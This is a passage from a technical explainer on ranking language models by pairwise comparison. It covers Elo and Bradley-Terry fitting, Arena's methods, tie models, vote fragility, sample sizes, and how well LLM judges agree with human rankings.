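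Elo's procedure updates ratings after every comparison. The program first calculates the expected score *E*<sub>A</sub> from the current ratings, using the formula above. It then compares this with the actual score *S*, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss:

new *R*<sub>A</sub> = *R*<sub>A</sub> + *K*(*S* − *E*<sub>A</sub>).

B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant *K* limits how far one result can move a rating. With *K* = 32, a common value in chess, two systems that both start at 1000 move to 1016 and 984 after A wins. If B wins the next comparison, it gains 17.5 points instead of 16, because A now has the higher rating. Each system has then won once, but B is three points ahead because its win came second.

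The effect can be much larger over a longer run. With A's 12–8 record against B, again using *K* = 32 and equal starting ratings, A finishes about 180 points ahead of B if its eight losses come first, but about 69 points behind if its twelve wins come first. A Bradley-Terry fit of the same 20 verdicts gives A a lead of 70 points in either case. These two orders are the extremes, and a smaller *K* would bring their results closer together, but it would also make new systems slow to reach their proper rating.

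Elo gives recent results more weight, which makes more sense for chess players, who improve and decline, than for a language model whose version is fixed. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) noted that hardly anyone had examined whether Elo suits competitors of constant skill. Elo is still used, sometimes alongside a second method. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) ranks models by Elo and adds Bradley-Terry ratings because they do not depend on the order of updates.

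### How Arena fits its ratings

Arena began with Elo updates in 2023, but its operators soon found that the ratings varied too much. Tuning *K* did not fix this, so they shuffled the votes 1,000 times, computed Elo ratings for each shuffled sequence and combined the results. The combined ratings were stable, but the uncertainty intervals taken from the same shuffles were too wide because they also included variation caused by the order of the votes.

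In December 2023 Chiang and colleagues announced a switch from Elo to Bradley-Terry. They had the whole history of votes and most of the models were not changing, so they didn't need a method that updates ratings one game at a time. The new ratings and rankings were almost the same as the averages over shuffled Elo runs. The confidence intervals were better, and were now visibly wider for models with few votes.

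The switch also made it important to separate versions of a model. Arena had pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4 under one name. Rated separately, the March 2023 version had 1201 points and the June version 1152, which predicts that the March version would win 57% of the time. Visitors might have preferred the March version, but the gap could also have come from changes in the voters and opponents after that version left the site in June. Chiang and colleagues brought it back to compare the two directly, and its performance held up over the first 1,000 new votes.

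Arena's later method, which Chiang and colleagues described in 2024, weights votes unequally. The site shows some pairs of models far more often than others, and an unweighted fit would mostly reflect those pairs. The best-fitting strengths depend on the mix of pairs because the Bradley-Terry model is only an approximation; if it were exactly true, any mix would lead to the same strengths given enough votes. Arena divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would show that pair, so that every pair of models counts equally.

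They considered two methods for calculating intervals. The *bootstrap* repeatedly draws a random set of votes from the actual votes, with repeats allowed, and refits the ratings each time. The spread of the results measures each rating's uncertainty. The "sandwich" formula calculates that uncertainty directly and remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model describes the win rates imperfectly. They chose the formula because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. In simulations where they knew the true strengths, its intervals contained them about as often as intended. Those simulations drew votes from a Bradley-Terry model, so they don't test how well one number per system describes real votes.

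Confidence intervals are wide when there are few votes. In the three-system example, A's estimated lead over B is 72 points, but the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −56 to 201 points.

Choosing which pairs of systems to compare can reduce the number of votes needed. Arena's sampling rule favours the pair for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty about its win rate. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, estimating the win rates to a given precision took 6,800 votes with random sampling and 4,400 with Arena's rule. The reduction was much smaller for the ratings, from 17,200 votes to 16,400. This is probably because a rating already draws on a system's results against all its opponents, so one well-chosen vote adds less to it.

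LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, has since released the code behind its leaderboards as a package called Arena-Rank. It calculates intervals by formula, without the bootstrap, and reweights the data for models with fewer battles. It can also include other features of a comparison in the model:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub> + *βx*)</sup>).

Here *x* describes something other than the systems' strength, such as a difference in style between the two answers, and the fit estimates its effect *β* along with the strengths. For example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports in a May 2026 entry that the site had begun turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. The votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added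 one feature for each bias so that the coefficients, rather than the ratings, would absorb these advantages.

A leaderboard also has to turn ratings into ranks. Arena ranks models by rating and reports a *rank spread* for each, which it calculates from the intervals. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. Suppose A's interval runs from 1040 to 1100, B's from 1010 to 1060 and C's from 960 to 1005. A and B each have a rank spread of 1 to 2, and C's best and worst ranks are both 3. Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied, so A and B share first place even though A's rating is higher.

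### Adding ties to the model

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties. The usual solution is to count a tie as half a win for each system, as Chiang and colleagues did in 2023 and *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* did in 2026. The fitting condition then uses observed points (wins plus half of ties) instead of observed wins. A 72-point rating lead therefore predicts that a system will earn 60% of the points against its opponent, rather than win 60% of the comparisons.

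Half wins are simple, but the resulting model cannot predict how often two systems will tie. Statisticians solved that problem decades ago by adding a third outcome and one extra parameter. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's 1967 model assumes that a judge perceives a noisy difference between the two texts and names a winner only if the difference exceeds a threshold. With a parameter *θ* of at least 1,

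P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*<sub>i</sub>/(*p*<sub>i</sub> + *θp*<sub>j</sub>),

P(tie) = (*θ*² − 1)*p*<sub>i</sub>*p*<sub>j</sub>/[(*p*<sub>i</sub> + *θp*<sub>j</sub>)(*p*<sub>j</sub> + *θp*<sub>i</sub>)].

The threshold on the log-strength scale is log *θ*. If *θ* = 1, the threshold is zero, ties disappear and the model becomes Bradley-Terry. A judge with a larger *θ* needs a bigger difference before choosing.

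Roger Davidson's 1970 model makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, with a parameter *ν* of at least 0:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*<sub>i</sub>/(*p*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>j</sub> + *ν*√(*p*<sub>i</sub>*p*<sub>j</sub>)),

P(tie) = *ν*√(*p*<sub>i</sub>*p*<sub>j</sub>)/(*p*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>j</sub> + *ν*√(*p*<sub>i</sub>*p*<sub>j</sub>)).

If *ν* = 0, this model also reduces to Bradley-Terry. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains the main difference between the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models. Davidson's model separates whether the judge picks a winner from which system wins, so once the judge has picked one, the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula gives the probabilities. In the Rao-Kupper model, the threshold affects both. A 1977 extension of Davidson's model added an effect of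 presentation order, similar to Arena's correction for the answer on the left.

The forty pairs show the effect of the extra parameter. With only two systems, both tie models can match the counts of wins, losses and ties exactly. The table gives X's lead over Y in Elo points.

| Treatment of ties | Lead from the person's verdicts | Lead from the LLM judge's verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half a win each | 35 | 53 |
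| Rao-Kupper | 38 | 53 |
| Davidson | 50 | 58 |
| Ties dropped | 50 | 58 |

Davidson's model matches the last row because the ratio of X's wins to Y's wins is *p*<sub>X</sub>/*p*<sub>Y</sub> (16 to 12 for the person). With three or more systems, the two rows would usually differ, since Davidson's model also uses ties as evidence that two systems are close.

The tie parameters describe the judges more than the systems. For the person, *θ* is 1.87 and *ν* is 0.87; for the LLM judge, they are 1.23 and 0.23. Under either model, the person would tie two equally strong systems about 30% of the time and the LLM judge about 10%. A single tie parameter fitted to both judges' pooled verdicts would describe neither judge well. A new instruction or a position swap alone could also change the LLM judge's parameter.

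Both models predict fewer ties as the systems move apart, but at different rates. With the person's parameters, the predicted shares of ties are:

| Lead in Elo points | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 28% | 29% |
| 200 | 23% | 27% |
| 400 | 11% | 20% |

In principle, a large collection of votes can show which curve is closer to the truth. A study from December 2024 fitted models of this kind to Arena votes, more than a third of them ties. The standard models, which use a single tie parameter for all pairs, still had prediction errors of about 10% to 20% on Arena data, so the study proposed giving each pair of systems its own threshold. There would be thousands of thresholds, and pairs that rarely meet have too few votes to estimate theirs separately, so the model calculates them from a few numbers per system. In the simplest case, each system has one tie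 number, and the threshold for a pair is the sum of its two systems' numbers.

If a tie only meant that two systems were equally strong, it would be odd for each system to need its own tie parameter. A cautious model that gives short, standard answers may tie with many opponents, while an eccentric model of the same average quality clearly wins some comparisons and loses others. The tie parameters can capture these differences in how often systems tie, but they can't explain why the differences occur.

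### What a human tie means

All of these methods except dropping ties treat a tie as evidence that two systems are close. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Ties made up between 30% and 40% of each set.

They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. Besides Elo and a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after every vote, they tried Glicko-2, a chess system that tracks how uncertain each rating is, and TrueSkill, which Microsoft designed to match players on Xbox Live. Each system predicted a tie when the two models seemed close enough. They then repeated the procedure without updating the ratings after ties, but still counted ties when measuring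 accuracy.

Ignoring ties improved the predictions, with average relative gains of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Leaving out the same number of votes at random brought no gain, so the improvement did not come from having fewer updates. The researchers also set the margin for predicting a tie using ratings that included ties, which if anything favoured the usual method of counting them.

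These gains are small, and accuracy remains modest. On the search votes, Bradley-Terry went from predicting 46.3% of results correctly to 47.3%. The test also used ratings that change after each vote, where a badly timed tie can do more harm than in a fit to all votes at once. Chen and colleagues tested Arena's kind of fit more directly. They rated 129 models once with ties and "both are bad" votes counted as half wins, and once with only the votes that picked a winner. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.999. With well over a million votes, the treatment of ties hardly affects the order of the models, though it still affects the size of the gaps between them. The correlation is weak evidence that ties would matter as little in a study with forty pairs.

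Tang and colleagues also looked at what does predict a tie. They had GPT-4.1 rate the queries in 3,000 battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If someone asks for the capital of France, both models will probably say Paris, so a tie is little help in judging which is stronger. Highly subjective queries produced somewhat fewer ties, perhaps because people react more strongly to creative writing. The researchers found no clear effect for the ratings in between.

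By contrast, the closeness of the two models' ratings had almost no effect on the tie rate. Ties were slightly rarer only in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. The researchers take this as further evidence that ties do not indicate equal ability. That goes a little too far, because the tie models also predict a weak effect. In the table above, Davidson's model predicts 30% ties between equal systems and 27% at a gap of 200 points. Most Arena battles pair models of fairly similar strength, so a nearly flat line is roughly what that model would predict. A single tie therefore seems to be poor evidence that two *systems* are equal, even when it is good evidence that two *answers* are.

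The meaning of a tie also depends on the voter's situation. Chiang and colleagues describe Arena's tie and "both are bad" buttons as options for visitors who are unsure, so some ties reflect doubt or impatience rather than a judgment that the answers are equally good. The professional translators in Song and colleagues' study had a middle option that meant "about the same". So a tie rate from one setting can't serve as a baseline for the other, or for an LLM judge whose ties come from a swap rule.

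### When both answers are bad

"Both are bad" votes add a different problem because they depend on a standard that changes over time. They were almost as common as ordinary ties in the log that Chen and colleagues studied. For the same pairs of models, their share rose while the share of ties stayed flat and the share of votes that picked a winner fell by 1.62 percentage points a month. "Both are bad" became more common in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, rising from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

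Harder questions seem to explain little of the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts lowered the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points, and it was still 1.30 points on easy, single-turn English prompts. New visitors were also harsher from the start. For the same pair of models, the chance that a visitor's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. The log contains no text, so harder questions that its labels miss could explain part of the trend, but the evidence for rising standards is strong. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, as models became much better and voters much more demanding.

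When voters' standards rise, the half-win rule can shrink the rating gap between two models even if neither model changes. Suppose the stronger model always wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 70% of all votes pick one and the rest count as half wins, the stronger model gets 61.7% of the points and leads by 83 Elo points. If harsher voting lowers that 70% to 56%, about the change that seven months of the 2024 trend would produce, its lead falls to 66 points. If ties and "both are bad" votes are dropped instead, its lead is 120 points in both cases.

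The share of "both are bad" votes can still measure satisfaction if an analyst corrects it for the drift. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. Across eighteen models with fixed versions, this correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They also suggest asking voters which answer in each pair is better and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable. The first question would supply a winner for the rating even when the voter dislikes both answers, and the second would record the dislike.

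## How far the rankings can be trusted

### Cycles and fixed opponents

A Bradley-Terry fit can produce ratings even when the verdicts contradict one another. Suppose A beats B 12–8, B beats C 12–8, and C beats A 12–8. Each system wins 20 of its 40 comparisons, so the fit rates all three equal. Three systems that tied 10–10 in every pairing would get the same ratings, so a reader who saw only the ratings could not tell the two cases apart.

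A cycle in so few comparisons may be due to chance rather than circular preferences in the judge. If three systems are equally good and luck decides each pairing, two of the eight possible combinations of winners are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. For the three 12–8 results, a chi-squared test of the Bradley-Terry model gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is weak evidence against the model.

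Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether LLM judges have circular preferences when chance has less influence. They started from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the answers of three models at a time, in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 4.0% of the instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences violated it on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of the gap, mostly because it was choosing answers by their position.

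These contradictions largely cancelled out over many instructions. When GPT-4 Turbo judged every pairing of 20 models, its win rates contained no cycles. A few cycles appeared when it judged each pair of answers only once, in a random order.

The win rates still departed from the Bradley-Terry model in smaller ways. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also one of the contestants, won 50% of its comparisons against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

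Such departures matter when a benchmark uses a fixed opponent. If a single score per system fully determined the expected win rates, the choice of opponent would not affect the order, because the stronger of two systems would have the higher expected win rate against anyone. But GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are level with GPT-4o as the opponent, while GPT-4 Turbo leads by 72% to 68% with Claude 3 Opus as the opponent. Xu and colleagues produced 20 rankings, using each model in turn as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all of them, and two rankings gave the same rank to 61% of the models on average. However, identical rank is a strict standard, and some of these changes are probably noise between models of nearly equal strength.

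The alternative to a fixed opponent is a round robin, in which every model meets every other. Agreement with Arena's ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.821 for the fixed opponent and 0.863 for the round robin. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the round robin reduced the number ordered differently from 17 to 13. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers helped much more, reducing the number for the fixed opponent from 35 to 17, though the Arena ranking used for reference was also corrected for style.

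Xu and colleagues also tried a tournament that avoids a full round robin for every new model by repeatedly matching the new model with one close to its current estimated strength. Each new model faces about log<sub>2</sub> *M* opponents on a leaderboard of *M* models, or five on a leaderboard of 20. The resulting rankings agreed with Arena's almost as well as those from the full round robin.

Brocai and Becker are less worried about intransitivity. None of their six models produced a strict cycle on either the school texts or the student essays. Most violations had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C", and this pattern made up 4% to 29% of all trios. It is reasonable if two gaps too small to notice add up to a noticeable one.

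Inconsistency on close pairs has little effect on a ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible winners differ by exactly the gap in log-strength between the texts. Reversing a verdict on two nearly equal texts therefore barely changes how well a set of ratings fits, while reversing one on a distant pair changes it a lot. Gemma-3-4B chose the same school text in both orders on only 22% of pairs, and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). This is reassuring for anyone ranking a wide range of texts, but less so for a leaderboard whose readers mainly want to know which of the top few models is best.

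### Removing a handful of votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined how few votes would have to be deleted from several sets of votes to change the model in first place. Trying every deletion would take far too long, so the paper uses an approximation. For two closely rated models, a program estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between them. It then deletes the votes that contribute most to the leader's advantage and refits the ratings to check whether the order actually changes.

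Upsets are the votes that most influence Bradley-Terry ratings, because the ratings are fitted so that each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. If a strong model has a predicted 95% chance of beating a weak one but loses, deleting that loss leaves its actual wins unchanged and lowers its expected wins by 0.95, so its rating must rise to make the two equal again. Deleting a win over the same opponent removes one actual win and 0.95 expected wins, so the rating hardly falls.

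The table gives the number of deletions that changed the leader.

| Votes | Judge | Votes deleted | Total votes | Share deleted |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arena, text | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, text | LLM | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena, images | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
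| MT-Bench | LLM | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the first row, deleting two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. Both votes were losses by the same version to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. One visitor had asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and the other wanted C++ projects for a student's CV. When the researchers showed GPT-5.1 the answers, it predicted that most users would prefer GPT-4's in both cases.

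The program looked only for votes whose removal would help the second-place model, and the leader may have suffered equally strange losses, so the result doesn't show that the two votes were errors or that the new order is right. Small random changes to the data usually left the leader in place. When the researchers deleted 1% of the text votes at random, about 575 votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In every other data set, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials. The worst-case deletion shows how small the lead was, but random deletion gives a better idea of how much luck in collecting the votes might matter.

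Rankings that report ties for first place have the same problem. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with Arena's ranks based on confidence intervals, deleting 29 of the 57,477 votes was enough to change which models shared first place. A very small change can separate two intervals that barely overlap, so any rule with a cutoff will be fragile for models near it.

MT-Bench's ranking was more robust than Arena's, probably more because of the size of the top model's lead than for the reasons the researchers suggest: its questions were designed to distinguish between models, and its human judges were experts, mostly graduate students. When the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed model from the Arena data, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of 2. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, not so far from MT-Bench's 92.

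The percentages also exaggerate the difference. MT-Bench has only six models, so each appeared in about 1,100 of the 3,355 human votes on average. The Arena data covers at least 45 models, so each appeared in at most about 2,600 votes on average. Most of the 57,477 Arena votes provide little information about which of the top two models is better, but they all count in the denominator.

The method can also miss fragile rankings, because the approximation adds up the effects of single votes, and several votes may have a large effect together even though none looks important alone. When the method finds a set of votes that changes the leader, the refit proves the result, but finding none does not prove that the ranking is secure.

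### Too few votes to separate close systems

If the lead is small, collecting more votes can help show whether it is real. The number needed depends on the size of the lead and the standard error. If one system beats another with probability 1/2 + *d*, ignoring ties, its observed share of wins after *n* independent votes has a standard error of about 1/(2√*n*).

A test at the 5% level declares a winner if the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. To pass that threshold 90% of the time, the true share must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it. The requirement is therefore

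*d* = (1.96 + 1.28)/(2√*n*),

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)²/(4*d*²) ≈ 2.63/*d*².

Halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) gives the example of a system that wins 56% of the time. For this system, *d* is 0.06, so *n* is 2.63/0.0036, or about 731 votes. A study with 200 votes would probably find no significant difference, and its author might wrongly conclude that the two systems are equally good.

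Lee recommends estimating *d* from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. A pilot that size can identify a large gap but can only roughly estimate a small one. If a system wins 56% of 50 votes, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. Depending on the true rate, the main study might need 66 votes or many thousands, and the system might even be the weaker of the two.

Ties raise the required number of votes further, because the formula counts only votes that pick a winner. If 30% of votes are ties, it takes about 1,040 votes to get 731 decisive ones. In the forty-pair example, X won 57.1% of the person's decisive verdicts. If that is its true win rate, confirming X's lead would take about 515 decisive verdicts, or about 740 pairs at the same tie rate.

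The same formula shows how little a gap of a few points on Arena's leaderboard means.

| Lead in Elo points | Chance of winning a decisive vote | Decisive votes needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50.3% | 317,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 51,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 12,700 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 3,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 515 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 134 |

A model with a 2-point lead would win about 503 of every 1,000 decisive votes against its neighbour. Even if a site collected enough votes to establish that lead, few users would notice the difference. The figures in the table are for direct matches between the two models. A leaderboard also uses their results against shared opponents, so it needs fewer direct votes, but indirect comparisons are noisier and take more votes in total.

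Many pairs of models are far enough apart that a few votes can separate them. Lee examined the 34 Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes and found a median *d* of 0.32, which takes only about 26 votes to detect. Six pairs (17.6%) had a *d* of 0.10 or less, with a median of 0.072, which takes about 506 votes. Six pairs are too few to estimate precisely how common hard cases are, and Lee notes that pairs with many votes tend to have a clear winner. On BigCodeArena, where people compare programs and can run them, 41% of comparisons had a *d* of 0.10 or less.

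A different set of prompts could make models easier to separate. For pairs of models that appear in both Arena and MT-Bench, Lee found that win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in Arena, and argues that curated questions therefore produce larger gaps. Lee's other figures do not support this. The median *d* was slightly smaller on MT-Bench, at 0.29, and 3 of its 15 pairs fell in the hard range, with a median requirement of almost 1,900 votes. The two sets contain different pairs of models, so neither comparison is conclusive.

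### A different judge

An LLM judge can supply thousands of verdicts cheaply, but they measure its own preferences. They are useful only if the judge ranks systems much as people do, which agreement on individual verdicts does not guarantee. Suppose people prefer X to Y on 60% of prompts, and an LLM judge reverses a random 30% of their verdicts. X wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the judge's verdicts and stays ahead, but detecting the smaller lead takes about 1,640 verdicts instead of 263.

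Another LLM judge is biased against X. It reverses 30% of X's wins and none of Y's, so it disagrees with people on only 18% of prompts. But those reversals lower X's win rate from 60% to 42%, which wrongly puts Y ahead. Collecting more verdicts from this judge would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Which pairs a judge gets wrong also matters when there are many items to rank. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that each agreed with people on exactly 60% of verdicts. The rankings became much less accurate as the disagreements shifted towards pairs that were far apart in quality.

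*System-level agreement* compares the final orders directly. Its simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, which *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) credits to Kocmi and colleagues' 2021 work on machine translation:

pairwise accuracy = (system pairs that both judges put in the same order)/(all system pairs).

If neither ranking contains ties, Kendall's tau is one less than twice the pairwise accuracy, so a tau of 0.8 means the two rankings agree on 90% of pairs. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out that ties are a minor problem when comparing averages over many texts, because these are rarely equal. With only forty verdicts per pair of systems, equal win rates are more common.

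Pairwise accuracy treats a pair of systems that people could barely separate the same as a pair with an obvious winner. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed *soft pairwise accuracy* to account for this uncertainty. For each pair of systems, they randomly decide on each prompt whether to swap the two systems' scores, then recalculate the difference between the averages, repeating this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random differences that are at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 means strong evidence that the second is better, and 0.5 means no evidence either way.

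With *p*<sub>ij</sub><sup>h</sup> for the people's p-value on systems *i* and *j*, and *p*<sub>ij</sub><sup>m</sup> for the LLM judge's, the measure for *k* systems is

soft pairwise accuracy = [2/(*k*(*k* − 1))] Σ (1 − |*p*<sub>ij</sub><sup>h</sup> − *p*<sub>ij</sub><sup>m</sup>|),

where the sum covers each pair of systems once. Four invented cases show how it differs from ordinary pairwise accuracy:

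| People's p-value | LLM judge's p-value | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the two judges favor different systems, but neither has much evidence, so the soft measure counts this as near agreement. In the third, the LLM judge picks the same system as the human judges, but with far more confidence than the human verdicts justify.

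The soft measure also distinguishes better between judges. Thompson and colleagues compared 21 automatic metrics by how well each ranked 14 English-to-German translation systems from 2022. Pairwise accuracy gave the metrics only 11 different scores, with five metrics tied on one value, while soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric a different score. Across six data sets, the soft measure raised the number of statistically significant differences between metrics by 31% on average.

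A high soft score does not mean that either ranking is right. In the forty pairs, the person and the LLM judge both put X ahead, with p-values of about 0.29 and 0.20. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 100% and soft pairwise accuracy is 0.92, but neither judge has shown that X is better. Even if the systems are equally good and the two sets of verdicts are unrelated, the expected soft pairwise accuracy is about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for pairwise accuracy.

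In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison of LLM judges by how they rank systems. They tested 48 judges on 63 systems that had answered the same 500 prompts. Forty of the judges came from ten LLMs, each with four ways of judging, and the other eight were reward models, which are trained to give an answer a numerical score. They compared the judges' rankings with Arena's ranking on difficult English prompts.

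The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B choosing from five labels between "very bad" and "very good", reached a tau of 0.83, which still means that about 166 of the 1,953 system pairs were in a different order. The judges that did best on a standard test of individual verdicts were not always the best at ranking systems. Scoring answers one at a time usually worked better than comparing them with answers from a fixed opponent, an old version of GPT-4. Gera and colleagues did not compare every system with every other, so their result is stronger evidence against using one fixed opponent than against comparison in general.

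A field of 63 systems includes many pairs that are easy to rank, which raises the correlation. Correlations can be much lower on narrower tasks. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing ideas, typically found rank correlations of 0.35 or lower between LLM judges and human panels, and changing the judge often reordered the models. It recommends against using LLM judges to select or rank models for this kind of work.

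Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko reached a more favourable conclusion in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (July 2026). Their benchmark tests memory systems, which find relevant passages in scientific papers to help a language model answer questions about those papers. The LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the answers from 0 to 10 instead of comparing them. They ranked nine set-ups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97.

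That result comes from only six questions, and the set-ups included a model with no access to the papers, which any competent judge should rank near the bottom. Rankings were less stable when systems had similar scores. On a second collection of papers, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro disagreed about which of three leading systems was best, although both scored all three within about 0.3 points of each other.

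Sheverev and colleagues also had people choose between pairs of answers without seeing Gemini's scores. When the scores differed by less than 2 points, the higher-scored answer matched the person's choice in 11 of 22 cases, as expected by chance. It matched in 9 of 10 cases when the gap was 2 to 4 points, and in all 29 when the gap was larger. The researchers therefore advise against claiming that one system outranks another on a difference of 1 or 2 points.

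The most direct test of LLM rankings against human ones is from November 2026. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges compare the answers from 4,000 Arena battles between nine systems, showing each pair in both orders. These judges saw the same answers that people had voted on, unlike the judges in JuStRank. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that the median tau with the human ranking would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

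| LLM judge | Kendall's tau with people | System pairs in the people's order, out of 36 | Significant results that matched the people's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 34 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 34 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 30 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 30 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 21 | 7 of 14 |

The last column covers the 23 system pairs on which the human votes had a statistically significant winner. Another ten pairs were compared but had no significant winner, so even a perfect judge might not have reproduced the human order exactly. GPT-6 Luna's poor result may also be partly because it ran with reasoning turned off. But the median of the other four judges was 0.78, still below the predicted threshold.

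Two cheap models matched the voters better than two larger ones did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than Arena visitors do, but they did not test this. The larger Claude models also favoured Anthropic's systems. Arena voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh out of nine, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku 4.5 marked Anthropic's systems down and GPT-6 Luna favoured them more than any other judge did.

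More verdicts did not correct these differences. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite reliably reached the same conclusion as people from a random sample of 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. GPT-6 Luna did not reliably reach that conclusion on 16 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. A judge that shares people's preferences can therefore be less noisy than individual voters, but more verdicts help little if the judge does not share them.

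Researchers without human votes sometimes check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. In this study, requiring Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes, but the two reached the same conclusion on only 8 of the 23 pairs, and one of those conclusions was wrong. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs but were both wrong about the same one, so comparing their results would not have revealed the mistake.

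## Counting agreement pair by pair

In the forty-pair example, system X has a win rate of 55% on the person's verdicts and 57.5% on the LLM judge's. But the two judges give the same verdict on only 21 of the 40 pairs: both prefer X on 12, both prefer Y on 8 and both call a tie on 1.

*Exact agreement* is the share of all pairs on which two judges give the same verdict, with a tie as one of the three possible verdicts. Here, exact agreement is (12 + 8 + 1)/40, or 52.5%.

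*Non-tie agreement* covers only the pairs on which neither judge called a tie. The two judges chose the same winner on 20 pairs and opposite winners on 5, so non-tie agreement is 20/25, or 80%. Both figures are correct, but reporting only the 80% leaves out 15 pairs, and the judges disagreed on 14 of them.

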